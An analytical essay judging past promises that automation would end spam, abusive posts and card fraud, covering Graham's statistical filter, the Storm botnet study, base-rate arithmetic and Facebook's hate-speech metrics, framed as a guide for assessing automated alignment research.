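# Promises that automation would fix the problems automation created: the record in spam, moderation and fraud, and what it says about automated alignment research

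## What was promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

Spam, abusive social media posts and payment fraud became much easier to commit once software took over work that people had done by hand. Since the early 2000s, technologists have promised that more software would put an end to them. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told the US Senate in 2018 that he expected AI tools to handle some of the nuances of hate speech within five to ten years. AI developers now have a similar hope that AI systems can do much of the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is called automated alignment research. The older promises offer a rough track record for judging that hope, but using it requires a rule for what counts as keeping a promise, because observers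 have called the same promise both kept and broken.

### How far automation created the problems

Unlike a million letters, a million emails cost almost nothing to send, and software can compile the address list too. In the findings of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, codified as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), Congress noted that many bulk mailers used programs to gather addresses from websites. It put unsolicited commercial mail at over half of all email, up from an estimated 7 percent in 2001. Congress also conceded that federal law alone could not solve the problem and that technological approaches would be necessary, so the idea that software would be needed to counter automated spam had official backing early on.

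Online services published what their subscribers wrote, including abusive posts, without an editor reading it first. In April 1995 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on an America Online bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Five days later Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson ruled that the company was not liable, reasoning in part that no such service could check millions of messages one by one. Congress also intended Section 230, the statute that protected the company, to remove disincentives to developing filtering technology.

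In a shop, a clerk could compare a signature and take an imprint of the card. Telephone and online sales have no clerk to do this and need only the card's details, as Bolton and Hand (2002) explain in *Statistical Fraud Detection*. Such sales already accounted for a high proportion of losses when they wrote. British card fraud losses rose from £122 million in 1997 to £293 million in 2000. The clerk's absence does not fully account for these losses, though, since the largest source at the time was counterfeit cards.

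"Created" is therefore a loose word for what automation did. People write the abuse and commit the fraud, which Bolton and Hand call "as old as humanity itself". Even in Zeran's case, some of the worst abuse came through an older medium, radio. An announcer in Oklahoma City read the posting on air and urged listeners to call the number, and death threats followed. The word fits spam best, because a program collects the addresses and sends the messages. In all three cases, automation removed a cost or a checkpoint that had limited how much harm one person could do. A filter can restore some of the checkpoint, but it doesn't change the person or the motive.

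Some of the harm is not visible in the data that software handles. Hand (2019), in *Fraud detection and statistics*, describes a cardholder who spends a large sum, regrets it, and reports the card stolen. The purchases become fraudulent although nothing about them has changed, so no detector could have identified the fraud from the purchases alone.

### Three levels of success

A promise to fix such a problem can mean any of three things. The weakest is that *the tool works*, meaning the software does its intended task at the accuracy its makers claimed. The second is that *the harm falls*, meaning people suffer measurably less of it than before, or less than they would have without the tool. The strongest is that *the problem is closed*, meaning the harm is so small or so stable that people can stop working on it and stop watching it. A test on sample data can show that a tool works, but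 showing that the harm has fallen requires evidence about victims. A problem is not closed while a company still needs a large staff to hold the harm down.

Claims about terrorist propaganda on Facebook show how easily two sides can argue about different things. In his 2018 testimony, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?*, Zuckerberg said that the company's algorithms already found and deleted 99 percent of propaganda from accounts related to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit monitoring group, replied the same day that it still regularly found extremist content on the site. Both statements could be true, because 1 percent of a large volume can still be a lot of content. And if the 99 percent was a proactive rate, meaning the share of removed items that software found before any user reported them, it left out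 items that nobody removed.

Facebook later drew that distinction itself. By 2021 its proactive rate for hate speech was over 97 percent, but Facebook (2021) wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company preferred to judge itself by prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content, which it reported had roughly halved. It added that its work in this area would never be done. By Facebook's account, then, the tool worked and the harm fell but would not end, which would fulfil a promise of a working tool but not a promise to end hate speech on the site.

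### Which promises can be scored

To score a promise fairly, we need to know who made it, when they made it, its deadline, the mechanism that was supposed to fulfil it, and what measurement would show whether it was kept. The speaker matters because a chief executive's words and a reporter's paraphrase often differ in what they claim. Without a date and a deadline, a forecast can be postponed indefinitely. The mechanism helps distinguish a forecaster who understood the problem from one who got lucky, since spam could shrink for reasons unrelated to the proposed method.

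Gates's promise has four of the five elements but lacks a measure. CBS News, in *Gates*, recorded the speaker, the occasion (the World Economic Forum in January 2004), the deadline and a mechanism, which was to make senders prove who they were. Gates said spam would be "solved", while a Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* expected it to fall to "a very manageable level". Gates was promising something close to a closed problem, and the spokesman a fall in harm.

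Verdicts on the promise differed depending on where spam was measured. Merill (2008), in *Bill Gates was right about spam*, declared the promise kept because Google's Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in one user's inbox in 30 days, let none through and flagged nothing by mistake. That is weak evidence about anyone else's inbox. The security commentator Graham Cluley, in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, looked at traffic across the whole network and declared the promise broken, because Microsoft had itself reported that spam made up 97 percent of all email.

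In Zuckerberg's case, by contrast, the paraphrase claimed more than he did. The Times of Israel's *Zuckerberg* quotes him on having tools that could get into "some of the linguistic nuances" of hate speech, which is a promise that a tool would work. The Washington Post's *Mark Zuckerberg believes AI will fix Facebook* paraphrased this as a claim that AI would solve the company's most vexing problems, and complained that he could not say when or how. It seems fairest to score the quotation rather than the headline. His ten years run until April 2028.

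Even an agreed measure can change when the harm has not. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), from Instagram's owner, Meta, attributes the apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Anyone scoring a forecast by that measure would have recorded a failure caused by a change in labelling.

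Sceptics have to meet the same requirements. "It will never work" has no deadline, and no result can count against it unless the sceptic says what working would look like.

### Reading a claim of accuracy

Developers usually state their claims as percentages, and people predictably misread these by looking at how good the detector is and forgetting how rare its target is. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) set out to measure this error among students taking a first course in machine learning, who might go on to build such detectors. A known remedy is to count cases in whole numbers.

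In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1 percent. A detector catches 99 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 990 harmful messages and misses 10 (false negatives), and it wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages (false positives). Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 99 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 990 out of 10,980, or about 9 percent.

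Bolton and Hand used the same proportions in 2002 to illustrate fraud detection in general. They were concerned about cost, because somebody has to examine all 100 flags to find the 9 real cases. If the system instead blocks everything it flags without review, it blocks about ten innocent customers for each fraud it stops.

If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged), then precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent, whereas cutting f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 50 percent. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued on these grounds that the false alarm rate limits a system for spotting computer break-ins. Overall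 accuracy is not a useful measure here either, because the detector sorts 99 percent of the million messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9 percent.

The same detector looks very different as the harm becomes more common:

| Harmful messages per million | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
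| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Spam makes up more than half of all email, so it belongs near the bottom row, while card fraud belongs near the top. This difference alone makes spam easier to filter than fraud is to detect, even with tools of equal quality. From the first row to the second, precision rises more than fivefold, but ten times as many harmful messages get through. A company that published only its precision would therefore appear to be improving while more harmful messages reached its users.

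The table also shows how a laboratory test can overstate a tool's precision. A developer who tests on a sample that is half harmful will measure 99 percent precision but may get only 9 percent in use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events but warns of this problem. It advises researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see the workload.

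Real figures need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The report also put wrongful removals at fewer than one in every 1,000 items produced. Both rates describe the same errors, but the second looks much smaller because it divides them by all content produced rather than by removals. Neither compares directly with the 9 percent above, since Meta counts removals after reviewers have had a chance to discard bad flags. Precision had risen slightly to around 91 and 92 percent by mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that a company that removes more content at the same precision makes more mistakes, and each mistake affects someone.

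Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to find what the detector missed. Facebook gets around this by sampling what people see. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, explained that the company draws a sample weighted by views and has people label it, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once. The resulting estimate, called prevalence, includes content that Facebook (2019), in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, described as never detected or reported. Prevalence still measures only part of the harm. Schultz defined total impact as views multiplied by the impact of each view, and admitted that the company could not compare impact per view numerically across kinds of content. Prevalence is also a proportion, so if people spend twice as long on the site and prevalence holds steady, they see twice as much abuse.

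### The world without the tool

A tool can reduce harm compared with not having it, even if there is more harm than before. Suppose attacks triple in the same year that a new filter halves the share that succeed. There are then one and a half times as many victims as the year before, but half as many as there would have been without the filter. A critic could honestly quote the first figure and a vendor the second.

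Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and noted that the figure would be much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology. The estimate shows that the problem was far from solved, but not that the filters failed, because judging that would require knowing what spam would have cost without them, which nobody can observe.

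The records that might help have usually been filtered by an earlier tool. Bolton and Hand cite a database of card transactions with a fraud rate of 0.1 percent, which an earlier system had already reduced from 0.2 percent. They also note that unnoticed frauds are recorded as legitimate transactions, and that the number of these may remain unknown. A test on those data would count a false alarm against a detector that flags such a fraud, and no error against one that misses it. Criminals also change their methods when they learn of a detector, while newcomers keep trying the old ones. An old tool that catches little may still be the reason experienced fraudsters have stopped using the methods it detects.

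A company could switch its detector off for a random group of customers and compare them with the rest. That would expose those customers to harm, and it wouldn't show the detector's full effect, because fraudsters would still be planning around the detector that protected everyone else. Cutting a tool back across a whole platform comes closer to showing that effect. Meta did something like this in 2025, when it made its automated enforcement more targeted, and it reported fewer mistakes, with the prevalence of violating content steady in most areas. But measured bullying and harassment rose on Facebook in the third quarter, and Meta attributed that and other increases largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers. Because the enforcement and the measurement changed together, the figures don't show how much of the rise was real.

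## Did filters solve the spam problem?

Three forecasts about spam from the early 2000s are specific enough to check. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, argued in 2002 that filters that learn from examples might make spam so unprofitable that spammers would stop sending it. Jeremy Bowers replied on jerf.org that such filters would stop working within a year of wide use. In January 2004, Bill Gates promised that spam would be solved in two years, mainly by making senders identify themselves or pay. Filters did better than Bowers expected, but spam lasted longer than Graham and Gates had hoped, mostly because messages cost so little to send and a spammer needs so few buyers.

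### How a statistical filter works

Early filters followed rules written by people. Graham (2002) reported in *A Plan for Spam* that searching for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in his collection and wrongly caught 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months writing such rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to recognise, and stricter rules caught more legitimate mail. He then let a program find the telltale words by counting how often words appeared.

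The program needs one collection of spam and one of legitimate mail. It splits every message, including the routing information and hidden formatting code, into tokens, which are words or similar strings. If b is a token's frequency per spam message and g is its frequency per legitimate message, the token's spam probability is p = b / (b + g). *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002) gives the example of "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones, so b is 0.2, g is 0.006 and p is 0.971.

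When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

Graham treated a message as spam if P exceeded 0.9. The formula assumes that tokens are independent evidence, which is not true of real words, and it starts from even odds that any message is spam. Even odds were a fair starting point in the early 2000s, when spam made up somewhat over half of all mail.

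Innocent words can outweigh suspicious ones. Suppose a message contains only two tokens, "cash", with a spam probability of 0.971, and the name of a friend who never appears in spam, with a probability of 0.01. The combined probability is about 0.25, so the filter delivers the message. Graham argued that spammers could not easily exploit this because the most innocent words are different for every recipient. In his own mail, "Lisp", a programming language, worked almost like a password. Misspelling a suspicious word didn't help spammers either, since the filter soon learned that the misspelling was an even stronger sign of spam.

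Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and, by his count, stopped no legitimate ones. By December 2002 he put its catch rate at about 99.7 percent. He measured this on his own mail with a filter trained on his own mail. He wanted everyone to train a filter this way, but his result is little evidence of how well filters would work for people who would never bother to train one.

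### Two forecasts from the same filter

Graham reasoned that a spammer's revenue is proportional to the number of people who respond, and nobody responds to a message they don't see. Filters that remove 95 percent of spam would cut revenue by a factor of 20, and those that remove 99.5 percent by a factor of 200. One spammer had told the Detroit Free Press that he charged $22,000 to mail his entire list of 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses a hundredfold, the value of that mailing would fall to $220, and Graham doubted that this would cover the spammer's costs.

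He put response rates as low as 15 per million. At that rate, the full list produces 3,750 responses, and the spammer's client needs about $5.87 from each to break even. After a hundredfold cut, the client gets 37 or 38 responses and needs about $587 from each to break even.

Graham recognized that the calculation works only if filters protect the people who respond to spam, and he suspected that those 15 in a million were also the people least likely to train a filter. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to ship filters already trained on mail that all their users had classified. He allowed that filters might not end spam, but said they would at least reduce how much of it people saw.

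In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a reply to Graham's August essay, Bowers accepted that the new filters would probably block at least 90 percent of the spam then in circulation. But he objected that "we're not fighting spam, we're fighting spammers". He expected spammers to build their own filters, test their drafts and send only what got through. A message that passes a good statistical filter has no obvious signs of spam, so other filters and people skimming subject lines would probably miss it too. Training the filter on such messages would make it treat phrases like "I think you should consider" as signs of spam, and it would then start blocking ordinary mail.

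Bowers predicted that less than one year after wide deployment, the filters would no longer work and inboxes would be worse because spammers had improved their technique. He offered to set a date with anyone who disagreed and meet then to check. His forecast can therefore be scored as strictly as Graham's.

Graham and Bowers imagined the same future spam, a short, neutral sentence followed by a link. Graham thought so few people would click on it that spam might stop being profitable, while Bowers thought no filter could distinguish it from real mail.

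### Gates and the cost of sending

Gates had been enthusiastic about filters shortly before his promise. In a November 2003 column quoted by Datamation, he described Microsoft's SmartScreen, a filter that learned from messages classified by nearly 200,000 customers, much as Graham had recommended. Gates wrote that, according to early reports, it was blocking as much as 95 percent of spam. By Graham's arithmetic, that would leave spammers with a twentieth of their revenue.

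Two months later, at Davos, Gates instead described ways to make spam harder or more expensive to send, three of which CBS News reported. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could manage, or the sender's computer might have to perform a calculation that takes little computing for a few messages but a prohibitive amount for millions. Gates thought the third method, payment, was the most promising. Recipients would set a price for mail from strangers and collect it only if the message was unwanted. "In the long run, the monetary (method) will be dominant," he predicted.

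Requiring senders to solve a puzzle or pay a fee never became dominant, and a stranger can still email almost anyone for free. Botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, would have weakened the scheme anyway, because the owner of a hijacked computer would supply the computing time or money. In November 2004, ten months after his promise, Gates again hoped to have spam under control within two years, as Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) pointed out.

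### Spam in transit and spam in the inbox

Brightmail, which filtered mail for large internet providers, put spam at 58 percent of email in December 2003 and around 60 percent early in 2004, according to Datamation. By March 2009, three years after Gates's deadline, it was 94 to 95 percent, according to figures from Google's Postini service in SC Magazine's *Spam back up to pre-McColo levels*. The security company Kaspersky (2026) measured 44.99 percent in 2025. The comparison is rough because these companies watched different customers' mail, and Kaspersky's total includes scams, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malware. But it is good enough to show that spam did not go away by 2006, or by 2025.

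However, the spam that is sent is a poor guide to the spam that people see. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a working botnet called Storm to find out what happened to spam after it was sent. Storm's operators controlled its infected computers through intermediate machines, which relayed the text and the address lists. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the messages passing through, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised site. They sent no spam of their own. The copy of Storm's online pharmacy returned an error when a visitor tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. A second site imitated the fake postcards through which Storm infected new computers, with a benign program in place of the malware.

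| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Fake postcards |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The researchers also added test accounts to the address lists. Gmail put about one in 14,600 of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. Kanich and colleagues warned against ranking the services on one campaign over a short period, but all three webmail providers did far better than Graham's filter in 2002, which let through 3 in 1,000.

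These rates make a large difference to email users. An average user with no protection would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008, according to *2008* (2009), Google's review of the year's spam. If all of it had been as easy to catch as Storm's, the department's filter would have let in about 59 of those messages and Gmail about 3.

On this evidence the three forecasts score as follows:

| Level of success | Graham | Bowers | Gates |
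|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | Expected it, and was right | Expected failure within a year, and was wrong | Identity checks spread slowly; puzzles and payment did not catch on |
| The harm falls | Right for people with good filters | Expected worse inboxes; wrong for the same people | Right for the same people, though mainly because of filters |
| The problem is closed | Hoped for it, and was wrong | Expected filters to fail at this, and was right | Promised it, and was wrong |

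Bowers deserves a little more credit than the first row suggests. By 2008 the large providers were not relying on word counts alone. Hotmail rejected most Storm spam before accepting the message, while Gmail accepted much of it and filtered it afterwards. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared at some point on a single blocklist of addresses that send spam. Of those listed only after they received their instructions, half were listed within an hour and a half. Bowers may therefore have been right that filters which read only the text would struggle. But he also wrote that automated filtering would have no alternative if they failed, and blocklists were an alternative.

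The Microsoft spokesman's weaker version of Gates's promise, that spam would become "almost an afterthought", was more accurate than the original. It was roughly true for someone using Gmail in 2008, but not for the companies running the mail servers, which still had to receive or refuse all the spam.

### How 28 sales could support 350 million messages

A spam campaign is profitable as long as the chance that a message leads to a sale, multiplied by the profit on that sale, exceeds the cost of sending the message. Kanich and colleagues cite estimates that mailing a million advertising letters costs at least $250,000. A letter campaign therefore needs responses from a percent or two of households, while spam can be profitable with almost none.

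The 28 attempted purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Anecdotal reports put the retail price of sending spam at a little under $80 per million, close to what Graham's spammer had charged. A merchant who hired someone to send these messages would have paid more than $25,000 to take in less than $3,000. In that sense the squeeze Graham described had arrived, although both filters and recipients who ignored the spam they saw contributed to it.

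Storm's pharmacy campaign carried on regardless. The researchers suspected that the botnet's operators were promoting the pharmacy themselves and so paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of email domains as the fake postcards, which could only have come from the operators because their purpose was to recruit computers into the botnet. If the researchers were right, the main cost was labour, which they guessed at two or three good programmers. The postcards also replaced machines the botnet lost. Only about one recipient in 265,000 ran the program that the postcards promoted, but across the whole botnet that rate could have added 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day.

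Spammers' costs fell along with their revenue, whereas Graham had treated the costs as fixed. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of the Storm botnet, which implies average sales of roughly $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $9,500 a day while the campaign was active. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam continuously at the active rate, sales would have come to about $3.5 million a year. These figures are based on 28 sales and could be far off, and Kanich and colleagues cautioned against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

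Graham's other condition, that filters protect the people who respond, also failed to hold. Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses Storm targeted. Among the rest, the researchers found many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence. Spammers who can still reach those inboxes have little need for the stealth that Graham and Bowers both expected. In October 2010, eight years after Graham used "viagra" as his example of an incriminating word, the Grum botnet was sending messages titled "VIAGRA® Official Site" with a picture of the pills. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this example from the email to the delivery of the goods.

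Spammers earned little compared with the damage they caused. Rao and Reiley drew on infiltration studies to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio must be higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States. A defence can therefore be worth a great deal to society without putting spammers out of business.

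### Cutting off the senders

In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting firm whose servers controlled several botnets. Google saw spam fall by 70 percent, and Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted only the spam that got past blocklists, which would mean that blocklists had already been stopping much of the missing spam. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge examined mail arriving at one medium-sized internet provider. He found a significant fall in spam overall, though not for every recipient, and some anti-spam methods became less effective afterwards.

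Spam volume took about four months to recover. By late January 2009 it had risen 156 percent from its low, which works out to roughly three-quarters of the old level, and Google (2009) found it fully recovered by the second half of March. Later shutdowns reduced spam for less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) describes a rebound in under a month after the provider 3FN went down, and in two days after Real Host did.

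Payment looked like a better place to intervene. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010, visited the sites behind them, and identified the sales organisations behind those selling drugs, replica watches and bags, or pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders to see who handled the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) placed them in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis.

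The important difference between the parts of the business was how hard they were to replace. A spammer could buy a web domain for under a dollar, and a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly handle the payments. Many of the sales organisations changed banks in the four months after the study, but the researchers saw only one new bank. They proposed that American card issuers keep a list of the banks involved and refuse them certain kinds of payment. The list could be updated faster than merchants could open new accounts. Virus Bulletin thought it an overstatement to say that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The study also covered only spam that sells goods, and a fraudster trying to get a victim's password doesn't need a merchant account.

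Verifying the sender's identity was the part of Gates's plan that did spread, but it took much longer than two years. Verification now rests on three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails. In February 2024, twenty years after the promise at Davos, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three, to offer one-click unsubscribing and to keep spam complaints low.

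Spam was still almost half of the mail that Kaspersky observed the following year, so the rules did not end it. They may have reduced it, but a worldwide share for a single year is not enough to show that. Authentication proves only which domain a message came from, and spammers can authenticate a cheap domain of their own. They can also send mail through a reputable company's domain. Kaspersky describes fraudsters who abused OpenAI's team-invitation feature to send their text from genuine OpenAI addresses, which an identity check would not stop.

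### The legitimate mail that filters lose

Graham considered losing a legitimate message about ten times as bad as letting a spam message through. He compared a filter that loses legitimate mail to an acne cure that sometimes kills the patient. He noted that these losses become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop looking in the spam folder.

By Graham's own figures, losing even a few legitimate messages can do more harm than the spam his filter misses. Suppose someone receives 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. The filter misses up to 50 of the spam messages. Graham counted a lost legitimate message as ten times as bad as a missed spam, so losing 5 legitimate messages, or one in 2,000, would do as much harm as all the missed spam. He reported no losses, but his collection held only about 4,000 legitimate messages. Even a perfect result on all 4,000 would be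 compatible with a true error rate as high as about one in 1,300. He could not have known from that test whether lost mail or missed spam did more harm.

The loss of legitimate mail is hard to measure on a larger scale because the recipient, who could recognise the mistake, usually never sees the message. Checking the spam folder recovers some of it, but then the recipient is doing part of the filter's work by hand. Mail that a server refuses never reaches that folder, and the recipient learns of it only if the sender notices the error and gets in touch another way. The benefit of filters is therefore smaller than the fall in visible spam. The evidence here does not establish how much smaller, though the continued use of filters suggests that most people find them worthwhile despite the lost mail.

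### AI-written spam and phishing

Language models weaken one of Graham's assumptions. He thought spammers could not fill a message with words that were innocent for a particular recipient, because they could not know which words those were. A model given someone's public posts can produce a reasonable guess at their colleagues, projects and tone. It can also write the bland, plausible messages that Bowers expected, without the effort he assumed spammers would need.

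Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, said in February 2026 that generative AI had significantly amplified the threat from phishing by letting attackers produce convincing, targeted messages with minimal effort. Kaspersky reported over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments in 2025, 15 percent more than the year before. It did not report how many of the messages were written by AI or whether those messages fooled more people. The rise in attachments is not evidence of either, so Dedenok's statement about AI's effect is an informed opinion.

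The economics of the Storm campaign suggest that AI would matter most in fraud that relies on personal messages. Storm's pharmacy emails earned $8 per million, or less than a thousandth of a cent each, which leaves almost nothing to spend on researching recipients and writing to them individually. A spammer could use a model to write a few thousand variants of one advertisement at little cost, but Storm's software already varied every message automatically. Personal messages make more sense where a single victim may lose thousands of dollars, as in the fake business correspondence that Kaspersky also describes. Because that kind of fraud needs far fewer messages, it could grow while the total volume of spam stayed flat.

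Better prose also doesn't hide the computer that sent a message, the domain it came from or the site it links to. Graham expected filters to end up depending on such evidence, and blocklists and authentication both use it. But Kaspersky found attackers hiding links in QR codes, which people tend to scan with a phone that has weaker protection than an office computer. It also found them persuading recipients to continue by phone or on a messaging service, where the email filter cannot check what is said. The hardest message to filter would be one written for one person and sent through a respectable company's own servers, as the fake OpenAI invitations were. It would have none of the suspicious words that Graham's program counted, and no suspicious sender to block.

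## Did automated moderation clean up social media?

A spam filter mostly has to recognise advertising and fraud, but a moderation system has to work out what a post means, because the same slur may be an insult or part of a complaint about one. Mark Zuckerberg cited this difficulty when he told the US Senate in April 2018 that tools for hate speech might take five to ten years to develop. Software has since taken over most of the searching for such posts and, during 2026, much of the judging. By Facebook's own measure, hate speech as a share of what its users saw fell by about half from 2020 to 2021. Yet Facebook's engineers estimated that the company was removing only a few percent of hate speech, and Meta has not published a test showing that its tools can now handle the nuances Zuckerberg described.

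### The promise and its first yardstick

Zuckerberg's wording was modest. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg* quotes him hoping for tools that would "be more accurate in flagging things for our systems". A tool that flags posts can leave the decision to somebody else, and he also said Facebook would have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of 2018. But he did expect automation to reduce mistakes. According to Inverse, he said there would be "a higher error rate than I'm happy with" until Facebook automated more of the work.

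He didn't say how to measure the improvement. One possible measure was the proactive rate for hate speech, which Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put at 23.6 percent in the last quarter of 2017. By 2021 it was over 97 percent. If that were the right measure, Facebook would have kept the promise before the five-to-ten-year window opened.

### How 97 percent and 4 percent could both be right

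In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied and released tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal research. One study from that year, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6 percent of violence and incitement. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprinted an older estimate that The Wall Street Journal found in the internal documents. In mid-2019 a senior engineer calculated that the posts automated systems removed accounted for 2 percent of hate speech views. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy.

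Facebook replied that software found over 97 percent of the hate speech it removed and that prevalence had fallen by almost 50 percent in three quarters. These figures are compatible with the engineers' estimates because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40,000, or 4 percent. Software found 38,800 of the removed posts first, and users reported the other 1,200. The proactive rate is 38,800 out of 40,000, or 97 percent, and doesn't count the 960,000 posts that stay up.

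Prevalence depends on how many views those 960,000 posts get. Suppose each hateful post would get 10 views, out of 10 billion total views on the site, and prevalence without moderation is therefore 0.10 percent. Removing 40,000 posts before anyone sees them lowers it only to 0.096 percent. But Facebook also reduces the distribution of posts that look hateful when it isn't confident enough to remove them. If that halves the views of the remaining posts, prevalence falls to 0.048 percent, even though 96 percent of the hateful posts are still online.

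The example counts posts, whereas the Journal's figures count views. If the engineers included only views that had taken place, they would have understated the benefit of removing a post before anyone saw it. Even so, it is hard to see how removals alone could have halved prevalence. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* reports that Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, made much the same point in the company's defence. He objected that the internal percentages left out posts that Facebook had ranked lower in people's feeds.

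A company can also raise its proactive rate by acting on fewer user complaints. The documents showed that around 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Suppose user reports in the example had previously led to 10,000 removals instead of 1,200. The proactive rate would have been 38,800 out of 48,800, or about 80 percent. Ignoring most of the complaints raises the rate to 97 percent, although the software finds nothing new and 8,800 more hateful posts stay up.

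Reporters misread the number too. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI now removed more than 97 percent of content deemed hateful or dangerous. If that were true, AI would have removed at least 970,000 posts in the example, instead of 38,800.

### Why Facebook removed so little

The low removal rate was partly a choice. Facebook wrote that it set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would affect people who were describing or condemning hate speech. The rarity of hateful posts supports this reasoning, because even a small error rate on harmless posts can make many of the removals wrong. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are hateful, and nine in ten removals must be correct. A system that removes 40 of the hateful posts can wrongly remove only about 4 harmless ones. A system that removes 900 can wrongly remove 100,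 but it has to recognise nine in ten hateful posts while wrongly flagging no more than about one harmless post in 10,000.

Showing a post to fewer people is a milder penalty, so Facebook could use it on weaker evidence. But the accounts that posted the material went unpunished, according to the Journal. And someone whose harmless post is shown to fewer people may never find out, like a sender whose email lands in a spam folder.

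Prevalence is the better evidence on whether people suffered less harm. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, published the first estimate for hate speech, 10 to 11 views per 10,000. By mid-2021 the figure was about 5. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) reported that prevalence had fallen by more than half in a year. He credited both better technology and changes to the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that users see. He also announced an audit of the figures by the accounting firm EY.

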